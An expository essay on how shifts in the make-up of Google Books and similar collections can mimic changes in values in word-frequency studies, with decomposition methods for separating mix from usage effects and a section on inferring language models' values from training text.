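# Corpus composition and the inference of human values from text

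## Word counts, text collections and the inference to values

A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for counting, analysis or training. Linguists use corpora to study language, and since about 2010 many psychologists and sociologists have also used them to study people. If the word "duty" appears less often in books from 1990 than in books from 1890, these researchers may infer that people came to care less about duty. Developers of artificial intelligence make a related assumption when they treat a language model's training text as a record of human values. Values here are what people consider good, right or worth pursuing, as distinct from what they write about.

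Both inferences start from a collection of texts. The people who built it chose which libraries to scan or which websites to copy, and those choices affected how much of the collection consists of novels, sermons, textbooks or online chat. Corpus composition is the breakdown of a collection by genre, source, period and kind of author. This breakdown can change from one decade to the next for reasons unrelated to people's values, and word frequencies can change with it.

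### How the counting works

The unit of counting is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. "Stock market" is a 2-gram, "the United States of America" is a 5-gram, and a single word is a 1-gram. Michel, Shen and colleagues defined a 1-gram more broadly in *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (2011), as any string of characters without a space, so numbers and misprints such as "excesss" count too.

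Raw counts are little use for comparing years, because later years have far more books. The collection that Michel and colleagues built holds 98 million words for the year 1800 and 11 billion for the year 2000. Researchers therefore use relative frequency, which is the count of a word divided by the count of all words in the same year. In 1861, for example, "slavery" appeared 21,460 times among 386,434,758 words, or about 5.5 times per 100,000 words. Its relative frequency peaks in the early 1860s, during the American Civil War, and again during the civil rights movement a century later.

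Dividing a word's count by the total number of words in the corpus for that year corrects for the growing number of books, but not for changes in the corpus's composition. The resulting relative frequency is an average over all the text from that year, in whatever proportions the corpus holds it. A single book can also strongly affect a word's frequency. For example, a biography of the engineer Gottlieb Daimler repeats his name on every other page. For such cases, Michel and colleagues suggested using the share of books that contain a word (for "slavery" in 1861, 1,208 books) instead of the number of times it occurs. Their own paper used only the word count, and most later work has done the same.

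### Google Books and the study of culture by counting

Most of this research uses books scanned by Google, which began scanning in 2004. More than 40 university libraries lent most of the volumes, and publishers supplied others. By 2010 Google had scanned over 15 million books. Michel and colleagues, a team from Harvard, Google and other institutions, selected 5,195,769 of these with good scans and reliable catalogue data, about 4% of all books ever published by their estimate. They left out periodicals. They could not release the books because of copyright, so they released tables showing how often each n-gram (a sequence of up to five words) occurs in each year, provided it occurs at least 40 times in the whole collection. Anyone can plot a word's frequency over time in Google's free Ngram Viewer, but the tables do not identify the books that contain the word.

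Google generated three numbered releases of its Books Ngram Corpus, in July 2009, July 2012 and February 2020. The second grew to 8,116,746 books and added grammatical labels that let users separate "burnt" the verb from "burnt" the adjective. Lin, Michel and colleagues warned in *Syntactic Annotations for the Google Books Ngram Corpus* (2012) that it is "not a superset of the first edition". Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Books Ngram Viewer Gets Fresh Data Through 2019* (2020) that the third reached the public viewer in July 2020 with data through 2019. Google therefore labels it "2019". Its English part alone has more than 2,000 billion words, compared with 361 billion in the first release. Google added a further dataset in July 2024 and now updates it quarterly, so a curve drawn today may not match one in an older article.

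Along with their dataset, Michel and colleagues proposed a research programme they called culturomics, the large-scale collection and analysis of data to study human culture. To look for censorship, they tracked the name of the Jewish painter Marc Chagall, which becomes steadily more common in English books from the late 1910s on. In German books his full name appears only once between 1936 and 1944, then nearly 100 times between 1946 and 1954. To study collective memory, they measured how quickly mentions of past years declined. Mentions of "1880" took 32 years to fall to half their peak and mentions of "1973" took 10, from which the team concluded that societies are forgetting their past faster.

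These two cases require different amounts of inference. Nazi censors kept a name out of print, so when the team inferred censorship from the name's absence, what they counted and what they inferred were nearly the same. Inferring collective memory from the digits "1973" takes a longer step, and inferring values from words takes a longer one still. Michel and colleagues knew that curves need interpreting, and compared them to fossils. As an example of how a curve can mislead, they noted that "the Great War" becomes rarer after 1941 because people had started calling it "World War I", not because they had lost interest in it.

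### A study of values: individualism in American and British books

*The Changing Psychology of Culture From 1800 Through 2000* (Greenfield, 2013) is one of the best-known studies to infer values from word counts. In it, Patricia Greenfield, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested a theory she had published four years earlier. The theory builds on the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies's distinction between *Gemeinschaft* (community) and *Gesellschaft* (society). A *Gemeinschaft* is typically rural and poor, with simple technology and education at home, while a *Gesellschaft* is typically urban and wealthy, with commerce and schools. The theory predicts that as a population moves from *Gemeinschaft* to *Gesellschaft*, its values become more individualistic and more materialistic. The United States made that move between 1800, when 93.9% of Americans lived in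 places with fewer than 2,500 people, and 2000, when 79.0% lived in urban areas.

Greenfield used the first Google release, restricted to about 1,160,000 books published in the United States between 1800 and 2000. She chose words that were frequent, had a fairly narrow range of meanings and fitted the theory. She preferred "choose" to "want", for instance, because freedom of choice is part of what individualism means. She based most of her argument on three pairs of opposed words and added two groups of single words.

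| What the words stand for | Predicted to fall (synonyms) | Predicted to rise (synonyms) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation against choice | obliged (duty) | choose (decision) |
| Giving against getting | give (benevolence) | get (acquisition) |
| Outward action against inner life | act (deed) | feel (emotion) |
| Authority, belonging and religion against the unique self | obedience, authority, belong, pray (conformity, power, join, worship) | child, unique, individual, self (baby, special, personal, ego) |

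Every word moved in the predicted direction over the two centuries. "Get" rose from about 10 occurrences per 100,000 words to about 40. "Duty" fell to less than a third of its starting level, while "decision" rose fivefold. "Choose" overtook "obliged" around 1930, and "get" and "feel" overtook "give" and "act" in the 1970s. "Get" did decline between 1940 and the 1960s, and Greenfield suggested that self-interest may have receded during the Second World War and the civil rights movement. She did not explain an early rise in "act".

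She included synonyms from Roget's Thesaurus in the table to guard against the "Great War" problem, where a word declines because people have found another one for the same thing. She repeated the analysis on about 350,000 books published in the United Kingdom and found the same pattern. She stopped at 2000 because Google changed how it selected books after that year. She also pointed to surveys in which American college students had become more narcissistic and materialistic since the 1970s, which agrees with the last part of the curves.

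Greenfield drew the strong conclusion from this evidence that the frequencies of words "reflect what is prioritized by a population". In *Psychological Adaptation to Urbanization, Technology Reflected In Word Usage*, the Association for Psychological Science's announcement of the article, she described a two-century shift towards "individualistic psychological functioning". She told UPI (2013) that the replications showed "the underlying concepts, not just word frequencies," gaining or losing importance.

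Many researchers have followed her. Solovyev's sympathetic review, *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution* (2024), lists similar studies of individualism in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and German books and puts the number of publications that mention the Google data at over 5,000. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* applied the method to moral concerns after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ulibarri, McCarty and colleagues (2026), in *Performative planning creates a values mismatch between wildfire plans and community needs*, studied what 2,268 American wildfire plans set out to protect, and used Google's frequencies to gauge the wider "cultural zeitgeist".

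### From word counts to language models

Language models are also built from collections of text, but they can answer questions. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A table of n-gram counts allows a crude version of this. If "America" nearly always follows "the United States of", it is a good guess for the next word. A language model can use far longer stretches of text. Its developers start with a pretraining corpus, which is usually enormous. The training program has the model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this across the corpus. The result, called a base model, continues text in the manner of the texts it learned from.

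Developers then change how the model answers through further training, called post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual stages. In the first, the model learns from example questions with good answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other, often through a reward model, which is a second model that scores each answer. Post-training can alter a model's expressed values, meaning the value judgements that its outputs show under a stated test. When Bhatia and colleagues put one of Meta's small Llama models through the first stage using real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of that training. The same base model, trained on a different set of example answers, hardly became more neutral and moved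 towards supporting immigration.

### The six premises

Inferring what people valued from word counts, and then inferring a model's values from what people valued, requires six premises. The following sections test each one.

1. The corpus samples writing in the same way over time. Greenfield relied on this when she ended her study at 2000 in order to keep the sampling constant. Michel and colleagues chose the same end point, and their supporting material names marked shifts in composition as "a potential source of error". Even studies of whole vocabularies seem to take consistent sampling over two centuries for granted, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds observed in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2017), a critique of how the collection came together.

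2. A change in overall frequency is a change in usage. "Get" became four times as common in the American books as a whole. On this premise, writers of the same kinds of book came to use the word more. The alternative is that books in which "get" was always common took up a growing share of the corpus, and in that case the rise is a composition artifact, an apparent change that comes from the make-up of the collection.

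3. Frequent mention of a value shows that people hold it. Greenfield's sentence about what a population prioritizes depends on this, and so does the common reading of a decline in virtue words as a decline in virtue.

4. The writers stand for the population. Few people in 1800 wrote books. Grant (2017), in *Exploring the Possibility of Peak Individualism, Humanity's Existential Crisis*, states the premise as an expectation about the direction of travel: as literacy spreads and publishing gets cheaper, the data should become more "representative of a whole population".

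5. A model trained on the text takes over its values. There is evidence that something of the kind happens in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, report on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences. Asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found a matching difference between the two model families before any post-training. The premise goes further, since it says that the values come from the text.

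6. Questions put to the model read those values out. Bhatia and colleagues build this into their definitions: a model's value on a topic is the average stance of its answers. What a model represents and what it answers can also come apart, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured the two separately, for judgements such as whether a statement is true. Post-training changed how the models turned what they represented into an answer.

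Different uses of text depend on different premises in this list. Greenfield's argument depends on the first four. A developer who treats today's web text as a record of human values is making a claim about a single moment, so the first two premises, which concern change, matter less than the third, fourth and fifth. A researcher needs all six if they train one model on the books of 1900 and another on those of 2000, ask both the same questions, and treat differences in the answers as historical change.

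If the premise fails, the book counts cannot establish that Americans became more individualistic between 1800 and 2000. The conclusion may well still be true, and the student surveys provide independent evidence about the end of that period.

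## What Google Books contains and how its supply changed

Comparing books from 1850 with books from 1950 makes sense only if the Google Books corpus samples both years in the same way. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds tested whether it does. Google publishes no list of the titles in the corpus, so they inferred what kinds of text it contains from the words whose frequencies had changed most between decades. They concluded that scientific and other professional writing took up a growing share of the English corpus over the twentieth century. Around 2000, publishers also replaced libraries as the main source of new books for the corpus.

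### One copy of each book

The corpus resembles a library that owns one copy of each title. A novel that sold a million copies adds its words to the count once, as does a monograph that sold 300. Prolific authors can therefore have a large influence on the counts, regardless of how many people read them. Pechenick and colleagues give the example of Lanny Budd, the hero of 11 novels by Upton Sinclair, who outranks Hitler in the fiction of the 1940s. Sinclair's novels sold well, but Lanny would rank just as high if nobody had bought them. The war may also have raised his rank, since the corpus contains less fiction during both world wars and a long series then makes up more of it.

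In *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?*, a follow-up on the vocabulary of fiction, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) wrote that the counts are "in no way reflective of how often these words are read". They suggested that sales figures and library loans could supply this information.

New editions are an exception to the one-copy rule. Google's catalogue lists each edition as a separate book, and Michel and colleagues report over three thousand editions of *Tom Sawyer*, including translations. A popular classic can therefore count many times, but a sentence Mark Twain wrote in the 1870s counts as 1950 English when it appears in a 1950 edition. The problem is worst in Hebrew, where the nineteenth-century part of the corpus is largely reprints of much older works.

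The one-copy rule applies equally to every year, so it does not by itself violate the premise of consistent sampling. But it makes the corpus's composition depend on the number of titles of each kind. If specialist titles multiply, the corpus shifts towards specialist language, even if the general public's reading habits stay the same.

### Measuring how far two decades differ

Pechenick and colleagues compared decades using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure from information theory of how much two sets of frequencies differ. Take a word with relative frequency p in the first decade and q in the second, and let m be the average of the two, (p + q)/2. The word's contribution, in bits, is

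½ p log₂(p/m) + ½ q log₂(q/m)

and the divergence is the sum of the contributions of all words. It is 0 if every word is equally frequent in both decades, and 1 bit if the decades have no word in common. An older measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the two decades directly and breaks down when a word is missing from one of them, because the formula then divides by zero. Comparing each decade with the average of the two avoids this.

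If a word is absent from the first decade and reaches frequency q in the second, the first term is zero. In the second term m is q/2, so q/m is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the word adds q/2 bits. A word that rises to the same frequency but was already in use adds less. "Get" rose in Greenfield's American books from about 10 to about 40 occurrences per 100,000 words, which adds roughly 0.00007 bits. A word that rose from nothing to 40 per 100,000 would add 0.0002. If two words both double in frequency and one is ten times as common, the more common word adds ten times as many bits. Google counts punctuation marks as 1-grams, and they are so common that they can come out near the top of the ranking.

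*Analyzing lexical change in diachronic corpora* (Koplenig, 2016) gives evidence that a ranking of this kind can detect changes in composition. It applied a closely related measure to the Corpus of Historical American English, whose contents are known. The compiler kept fiction at around half of every decade, but the share of plays varies and reaches roughly a tenth in the 1810s. The measure picked out the 1810s as unlike the other decades, and the words responsible included "Enter", "Exit" and "SCENE", along with characters' names from particular plays. Word counts alone were enough to detect the drama, and the compiler's records confirmed it. Google Books has no such records, so a reader has to judge from the words themselves what kind of text has been added.

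### The signs of scientific writing

Pechenick and colleagues applied the measure to the general English and English Fiction sets of the first two releases, comparing decades between 1800 and 2000. In the general English sets, much of the twentieth-century change seems to reflect the conventions of research writing. Capitalized "Figure", as in "Figure 3", becomes more common than "figure" in the 1960s. Parentheses and years contribute most to the change from the 1950s to the 1980s, as one would expect if more of the text contained citations such as "(Smith, 1978)".

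Changes in the first release's Fiction set are also full of medical vocabulary, although one would expect a collection of novels to contain no laboratory reports. Researchers who used that set to avoid academic prose were therefore still counting it. Only the second release's Fiction set was not heavily influenced by professional texts.

Part of the rise of "Figure" and "percent" reflects a change in spelling convention rather than more science. Koplenig pointed out that American books had earlier abbreviated "Figure" to "Fig." or "F." and had written "percent" as "per cent". But he also found that "data", "model" and "research" became more common in the English books between the late 1950s and the end of the century. Their equivalents also became more common in the French, German, Italian and Spanish books, and American spelling conventions cannot explain that rise.

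In the same comparisons, Koplenig found a rise in "women", "femmes", "Frauen" and "mujeres". Feminism is an obvious explanation, although some of the increase could come from academic books about women, which are part of the growing scholarly share. Cultural changes and changes in corpus composition can both appear in the same ranking, and the calculation cannot distinguish between them.

It is also unclear how much of the growth in scientific text comes from which books Google scanned. The twentieth century produced more research, so even a representative sample of its books would contain more. But most of the scanned volumes came from university libraries, which buy research monographs and fewer popular romances. Without the books' titles, nobody can say how much of the growth comes from each cause. Either cause makes the corpus harder to use for studying values, because the average book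 from 1990 is a different kind of book from the average book from 1890.

Because scanning might favour some subjects, Michel and colleagues built one collection to correct for it. They selected a million English books, with at most 6,174 from any year, and matched each year's mix of subjects to that of Google's much larger catalogue. This removes the bias from scanning but preserves changes in what publishers brought out. Google writes in its description of the set that "there are more computer books in 2000 than 1980". Google issued the set only in the first release.

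### Are societies forgetting the past faster?

The finding that societies are forgetting their past faster depends on mentions of years, which Pechenick and colleagues identified as a mark of scholarly text. The curves for later years fall sooner and also peak higher. Michel and colleagues took the higher peaks to mean that "precise dates are increasingly common".

Citations offer a more mundane explanation. Scientists tend to cite recent work, so papers written in 1976 cite many more papers from 1973 than those written in 1990 do. Each citation includes the publication year. As scholarly text takes up more of the corpus, citations add a tall, brief peak to each year's curve that has little to do with how well people remember the year's events.

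Pechenick and colleagues checked this against the second release's Fiction set, where citations are scarce. The peaks rise over time in the full English corpus, as Michel and colleagues had reported, but not in fiction. If people in general had come to write more about the current year, the peaks should have risen at least a little in fiction too.

The claim about forgetting concerns how fast a peak declines, not how high it is. Michel and colleagues estimated that speed from the slope of each curve between 5 and 25 years after the year in question, when citations are dropping away. Suppose, for illustration, that mentions of a year in history books halve every 30 years and citations of it halve every 8. If citations make up half of all mentions at the start, the total halves in about 14.5 years, although historians are forgetting no faster than before. This does not show that collective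 memory stayed the same. Novels are a poor place to look for dates, and people may indeed dwell less on the past, but the falling half-lives in the full corpus are no longer good evidence that they do.

### From library shelves to publishers' files

Google scanned books from libraries, where librarians had already chosen what to buy and keep, and from publishers, who had supplied over two million of the books scanned by 2010. Michel and colleagues report that Google cut the spines off publishers' copies and fed the pages through industrial scanners, but laid library books in a cradle under cameras that corrected for the curve of the page. They stopped at the year 2000 because of a change in sampling, which they traced to the start of Google's scanning in 2004.

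The most extreme case is 2008. In *Biblio bizarre*, the historian Benjamin Schmidt (2014) estimated that almost 45% of the books in that year's sample came from BiblioBazaar, a company that sells reprints of out-of-copyright books. He searched the counts for publishers' names. This is normally a bad way to measure a publisher's share, because academic books cite Harvard University Press in their footnotes whether or not it published them. But BiblioBazaar barely existed before 2008, and hardly anyone else would have had reason to mention it, so a book containing its name was almost certainly one of its own.

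The company printed a copy only when someone ordered one, so it needed little more than a cover file, a file of the pages and a catalogue entry to add a title. Its president told *Publishers Weekly* that it had "produced" 270,000 titles in this sense in 2009. Such titles distorted the word counts. After centuries of decline, "thou", "thee" and "thy" rise fivefold in 2007 and 2008, although English speakers had not gone back to using these pronouns.

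Schmidt looked for a similar break in earlier years. Harvard's books drop out of the corpus after 1922, close to the date when American copyright then began to apply, and most medical terms seem to become rarer as a result. He found shifts of a few percentage points, which he thought too small to take seriously in data this noisy. This counts in favour of the corpus before 2000, because changing one library among dozens has little effect, whereas letting publishers select the books can replace nearly half of a year's books.

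A reader of Schmidt's post objected that the older selection was never neutral either. A book from 1720 is in the corpus because people thought it worth keeping for three centuries, whereas a book from 1990 only had to reach a library shelf. If so, the early part of the corpus leans towards writing that later generations valued, and a study of values that starts there partly measures those generations' taste. This bias does not depend on a break around 2000, so ending a study before that year does not remove it.

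### Wrong dates, misread letters and missing records

Google assembled its catalogue from over 100 sources, including library records, booksellers' lists and the files of some 30,000 partner publishers, and these often conflicted. Most dating errors came from volumes that bind several works together. Journals were the worst, since catalogues often gave every volume the year of the first issue. Michel and colleagues wrote a filter, the "Serial Killer", to remove periodicals and other serials. It removed 29.4% of the English books. An annotator then checked 1,000 of the remaining books by hand and found that 5.8% had dates that were off by more than five years. The figure was 27% in an unfiltered sample, though the two samples are not strictly comparable.

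The filter also affected the mix of publications in the corpus. Titles such as "Journal of" accounted for only 2 of the 29.4 percentage points it removed. It removed the rest because the author field was blank, held too many names or contained a word such as "committee". It must therefore have removed anonymous books and official reports along with the journals, and there is no reason to think that such books and reports were equally common in 1820 and 1980.

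Scanning errors are easier to see. Before the early nineteenth century, printers used a long form of the letter s at the beginning and in the middle of words, and the recognition software often misread it as an f. "Best" became "beft" and "said" became "faid", so the modern spellings look rarer in early books than they were. Pechenick and colleagues limited their study of fiction to books from 1820 onward to avoid the worst of these errors. Google uses "beft" to show that the mistake is less common in its later releases.

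Greenfield used data from the first release, starting in 1800. Six of the 14 words she expected to rise have an s that printers would have set in the long form: "choose", "decision", "acquisition", "self", "special" and "personal". Only one of the 14 she expected to fall, "worship", does. Misreadings of the long s therefore favour her theory in the first years of her curves. They cannot explain a trend that continues through the twentieth century, but they could affect a figure such as the fivefold rise of "decision", which depends on its starting point. The quality threshold for scans was also lower in her American set (60%) than in the main English corpus (80%), and the set's makers considered its records of where books were published less reliable than its publication dates.

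The missing list of titles is harder to fix than misread letters, which better software can correct. It affects even the Nazi suppression of names, the example in which the inference from words seemed most direct. Michel and colleagues took lists of artists and writers whose work the Nazis banned and found that their names became rarer in German books under the regime, by 76% for philosophers and 60% for political writers. Names of Nazi party members rose by 500%. Koplenig (2015), in *The Impact of Lacking Metadata*, reconstructed what he could of the German corpus for those years and found it strongly biased towards books published in Switzerland. He argued that without records of the books, it is unclear whether the results reflect censorship at all.

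That is a strong way to put it, since the blacklists are historical documents and nobody doubts that the Nazis enforced them. His finding is a bigger problem for the second use Michel and colleagues made of the counts, which was to propose finding unknown victims by looking for people whose names were much rarer between 1933 and 1945 than before and after. Nearly one name in ten fell below a fifth of its usual level. But German law did not bind publishers in Zurich, and a Swiss author might leave out a provincial German politician from lack of interest. With more Swiss books in the sample, that politician could look suppressed when he was not.

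Michel and colleagues had argued that there is a limit to how biased a corpus can be if it holds about 4% of all books ever published. The Swiss case is a fair answer to that, because a sample of that size can still be very lopsided. Koplenig made the point by adapting a saying from corpus linguistics, "size cannot make up for a lack of metadata".

### What remains usable, and the release of 2020

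Pechenick and colleagues proposed that researchers keep using the corpus, but more as a lexicon than as a body of text, to see which words were in the language and roughly when. For anything more, they considered only the second release's Fiction set suitable without extensive metadata or heavy processing. In a follow-up, they found that even this set contains a good deal of scholarly writing about fiction, increasingly so towards the end of the twentieth century. They suggested that a future version separate this writing from the fiction itself.

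This may be too strict for one class of findings. Michel and colleagues tested their data on names that should become common at a known date. Of 44 American presidents and British monarchs, 42 became more than ten times as frequent in the decade after they took office, when one would be expected to by chance. For treaties the figure was 85 out of 92. A slow change in the proportion of science books could not produce such jumps. The general English counts therefore look trustworthy when a specific word jumps at a date known from other sources. They look doubtful when an ordinary word gradually rises or falls over a century, which is the kind of change that studies of values almost always rely on.

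Later releases of the Google Books corpus corrected errors in text and catalogue records, but these corrections do not keep the proportions of different kinds of books steady. Google Research's *Ngram Viewer 2.0* announced better character recognition and fewer conflicts between library and publisher records in the second release, and the 2020 release continued in the same direction. Defenders of the corpus say that these releases have dealt with the criticism. Solovyev writes that Google responded promptly and greatly improved the second and third versions, and he and his co-authors have argued that the corpus is balanced both overall and year by year. However, Pechenick and colleagues examined two releases, including the second, and the second release's general English set still showed the growth of scientific text.

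The 2020 release is in some ways worse, because its data run to 2019 and so include two decades of books from after the supply changed. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), a post on a blog about historical political economy, summarises Schmidt's findings on this release. Reprints are still coming in, and "thou", "thee" and "thy" spike again around 2016. The share of fiction also rises sharply after 2000, which became central to a later dispute over signs of depression in books. The general English set thus shifts towards scientific prose for much of the twentieth century and towards novels in the twenty-first. These two shifts alone could make a word typical of personal storytelling become less frequent and then recover.

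The approval of the second Fiction set also does not automatically extend to its successor, because Google defines fiction as whatever a library or publisher has identified as fiction, and the balance between those two sources has changed. Academic papers accompanied the first two releases, but the third seemed "basically undocumented", according to a remark by Schmidt reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2021). At the end of 2025, *Survey on information requirements on the Google Books Ngram Corpus* (Richter, Matteucci and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 articles on these and similar counts and still described the exact composition of the corpus as unknown.

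Sampling is therefore inconsistent in any general English curve that crosses the year 2000. There is no sign of such a sharp break before then, but the kinds of books in the corpus changed slowly throughout the period in which Greenfield and her successors looked for slow changes in values. Broadstreet recommends HathiTrust+Bookworm as an alternative, a tool that Schmidt built with Peter Organisciak and J. Stephen Downie on the digital library HathiTrust. It keeps each book's catalogue record, so a researcher can plot the frequency of "duty" separately for works of law, religion and fiction.

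## Telling a change of mix from a change of usage

Separate curves for "duty" in law, religion and fiction are more useful than a single curve. The single curve is a weighted average, so it can move because writers change their usage or because the genres' shares of the corpus shift. Anyone who knows those shares and the word's frequency in each genre can therefore use arithmetic to test the second premise, that a change in overall frequency is a change in usage.

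### Splitting a change into two parts

Let s be a genre's share of all the words in the corpus, and let r be the rate at which books of that genre use the word, in occurrences per million words. The overall frequency F is the sum of share times rate over all n genres:

F = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

In a later year a genre has share s′ and rate r′, so its contribution has changed by s′r′ − sr. This is equal to

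(s′ − s) × (r + r′)/2 + (s + s′)/2 × (r′ − r)

as multiplying out the brackets will confirm, since the terms sr′ and s′r cancel. Adding up the left-hand part over all genres gives the mix effect, which is the change in shares at average rates. Adding up the right-hand part gives the rate effect, which is the change in rates at average shares.

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this split in 1955 as a way to compare death rates. A town of pensioners has more deaths per thousand people than a town of students, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. Kitagawa's formula separates the part of the difference that comes from age from the part that comes from health. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* states that the formula suits any total that is a composition multiplied by a set of rates. A word's overall frequency is such a total. *Oaxaca-Blinder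 meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) points out that the formula needs only the shares and rates, not individual records. A library could therefore publish genre totals that allow the calculation without releasing any copyrighted text.

We can count the word "feel", which Greenfield used as a sign of attention to inner life, in an invented corpus that holds only fiction and other books.

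| | Fiction's share | "Feel" per million words of fiction | "Feel" per million words elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 900 | 200 | 270 |
| Fiction grows, usage stays the same | 30% | 900 | 200 | 410 |
| Fiction grows, usage falls by a tenth | 30% | 810 | 180 | 369 |

In the middle row, the overall frequency rises by half, although nobody has changed how they write. In the bottom row, every kind of writer uses "feel" less than before, yet the overall frequency still rises by 99. The average rates are 855 in fiction and 190 elsewhere, so the mix effect is 0.2 × 855 − 0.2 × 190, or +133. The average shares are 20% and 80%, so the rate effect is 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × (−20), or −34.

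Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A trend that appears within every group runs the opposite way in the pooled data. Underwood, Kimutis and Witte see this as the real worry behind many scholars' distrust of very large samples (*NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*). They advise repeatedly dividing a collection into parts and checking whether the trend survives in each.

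A change of mix cannot alter the overall frequency of a word that is equally common in every genre. Nor can it raise a word's overall frequency above the rate in the genre that uses it most, because an average cannot exceed its largest component. By 2000 "get" occurred about 40 times per 100,000 words in Greenfield's American books. If no genre used it that often around 1800, then a change in the shares of the existing genres cannot explain the whole of its rise. Plays and novels full of dialogue would be the ones to check. Genres that did not exist in 1800, such as the detective story, are harder to deal with because they have no earlier rate to put into the formula.

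Using averages is a choice. With the old rates instead, the mix effect in the example would be +140, and with the old shares the rate effect would be −27. That leaves a remainder of −14, which arises because the genre that grew is also the one where "feel" lost the most occurrences. Kitagawa also published a three-part version that reports this remainder separately. The averaged version adds half of it to each effect.

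Expressing the parts as percentages of the total change is also unwise, since the mix effect in the example is 134% of the rise. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity hospital in Kazakhstan, found that mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Changes within birthweight groups contributed −8.01, and a change in birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers withdrew an earlier statement that about 95% of the improvement came from within the groups. When they pooled several years at each end of the period, the contribution from birthweights changed sign, to −0.91. In a study of words that compares one early year with one late year, the sign of the mix effect could also depend on which years are chosen.

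### Staying inside one genre

The simplest way to avoid a mix effect is to count within a single genre, as Pechenick and colleagues did with fiction. But this requires knowing which books are fiction, and although librarians assigned subject headings early on, they began to label genres only towards the end of the twentieth century. Underwood and colleagues took 2,496 titles that readers had confirmed as fiction and searched their catalogue records for "novel", "fiction" or "short stories". More than half of the titles from before 1900 had no such label, and books by obscure writers may be the most likely to lack one.

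They filled the gap with statistical models, trained on hand-labelled volumes to recognise fiction from features such as vocabulary, punctuation and the number of words per line. They ran the models over the digital library HathiTrust and got a list of 210,305 volumes. The models missed 9 to 14% of the fiction, and about 9% of the volumes they picked are not fiction. Recognising fiction by its vocabulary and then studying the vocabulary of fiction is also somewhat circular.

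Better labels can create a false trend. In a sample from this collection, the share of children's fiction falls sharply over the last 40 years, even though its share of publishing was probably growing. This is likely because recent catalogues label children's books more consistently, so the team could remove more of them.

Such errors have little effect on a strong trend. Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac found that a set of words for physical description, starting with "hard", roughly doubled in frequency in British novels over the nineteenth century. Underwood and colleagues found almost the same slope in their own data, both before and after they removed the misclassified and misdated books. The trend was also the same in a random sample, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women, and among the most reprinted books. They argue that after results like these, sceptics should provide some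 evidence too, which seems fair. But all of these samples come from one library, HathiTrust, which holds just over half of the nineteenth-century fiction that *Publishers Weekly* listed and under a quarter of the twentieth-century fiction. Comparing the samples can't show whether the missing books differ from the rest.

The makeup of a genre also changes. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) tested whether vocabulary alone can distinguish short stories from novels. They matched 710 story collections with 710 novels of the same dates and measured each volume's use of 200 "topics", which are groups of words that tend to occur together. From these measurements, a model could tell the story collections from the novels with about 80% accuracy. Novels had more of a topic with words such as "years" and "days", while story collections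 had more of one that includes "seemed", "moment" and "felt".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that story collections use "feel" 1,200 times per million words and novels use it 800 times. If stories grow from a quarter of fiction to half, the rate for fiction as a whole rises from 900 to 1,000, and a researcher who treats fiction as one genre will report a change in usage. Separating stories from novels correctly attributes the increase to the mix effect. The formulas in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* handle any number of factors, so a researcher could also add country, publisher and source library. However, no list of divisions is complete, and each added division leaves fewer books per group.

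Comparing groups of similar texts over the same years can also help distinguish a change of mix from a change of usage. Broadstreet describes work by Sebastian Ottinger and Max Winkler on newspapers in the American South after the 1892 election, when the biracial Populist Party was threatening the Democratic elite. Stories that stirred up racial hatred became more frequent, but only in newspapers affiliated with the Democrats. If newspapers in general had started printing more of these stories, the rise would have appeared in the other papers too.

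### Reweighting and catalogue data

Reweighting keeps all the genres but counts them in fixed proportions every year. In the example, holding fiction at 10% turns the rise from 270 to 369 into a fall from 270 to 243. Holding it at 30% gives a fall from 410 to 369. The rate effect of −34 is the average of these two changes, −27 and −41. When usage rises in one genre and falls in another, even the direction of the result can depend on the chosen proportions, so a researcher needs a reason for choosing them.

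Reweighting requires a genre label for every book and enough text of each genre in every period. If novels supply 1% of a decade's words and the target is 10%, each novel counts ten times. A single long series, like Upton Sinclair's, could then noticeably change the total.

Google's tables have no labels, so researchers need other sources. The HathiTrust Research Center's *HathiTrust+Bookworm* plots word trends in 13.7 million works, including books still in copyright. Users can filter the works by subject class, language and place of publication, which can show where a value word was used. *Using the Hathi Trust Bookworm Tool* breaks down books that mention "democracy" and finds a surprising number in the class "Education", especially around the Second World War. A single curve for "democracy" would combine those books with works on politics, so a reader might mistake a rise in writing about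 schools for a general rise in democratic feeling.

*Word Frequencies in English-Language Literature, 1700-1922* (Underwood, Capitanu and colleagues, 2015) is a more exact source for books up to 1922. It gives separate counts for fiction, drama and poetry, and includes only the pages that belong to the genre, so a scholarly preface doesn't add to a novel's total. Its yearly summaries still cover everything published in a given year, and Underwood and colleagues warn that this may not be the cross-section a researcher wants.

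Catalogue data also have gaps. Bookworm's main subject division is the Library of Congress classification, which groups books by subject more than by genre and puts novels and literary criticism in the same broad class. Some volumes have no class, so a search by class leaves them out. The collection also contains duplicates.

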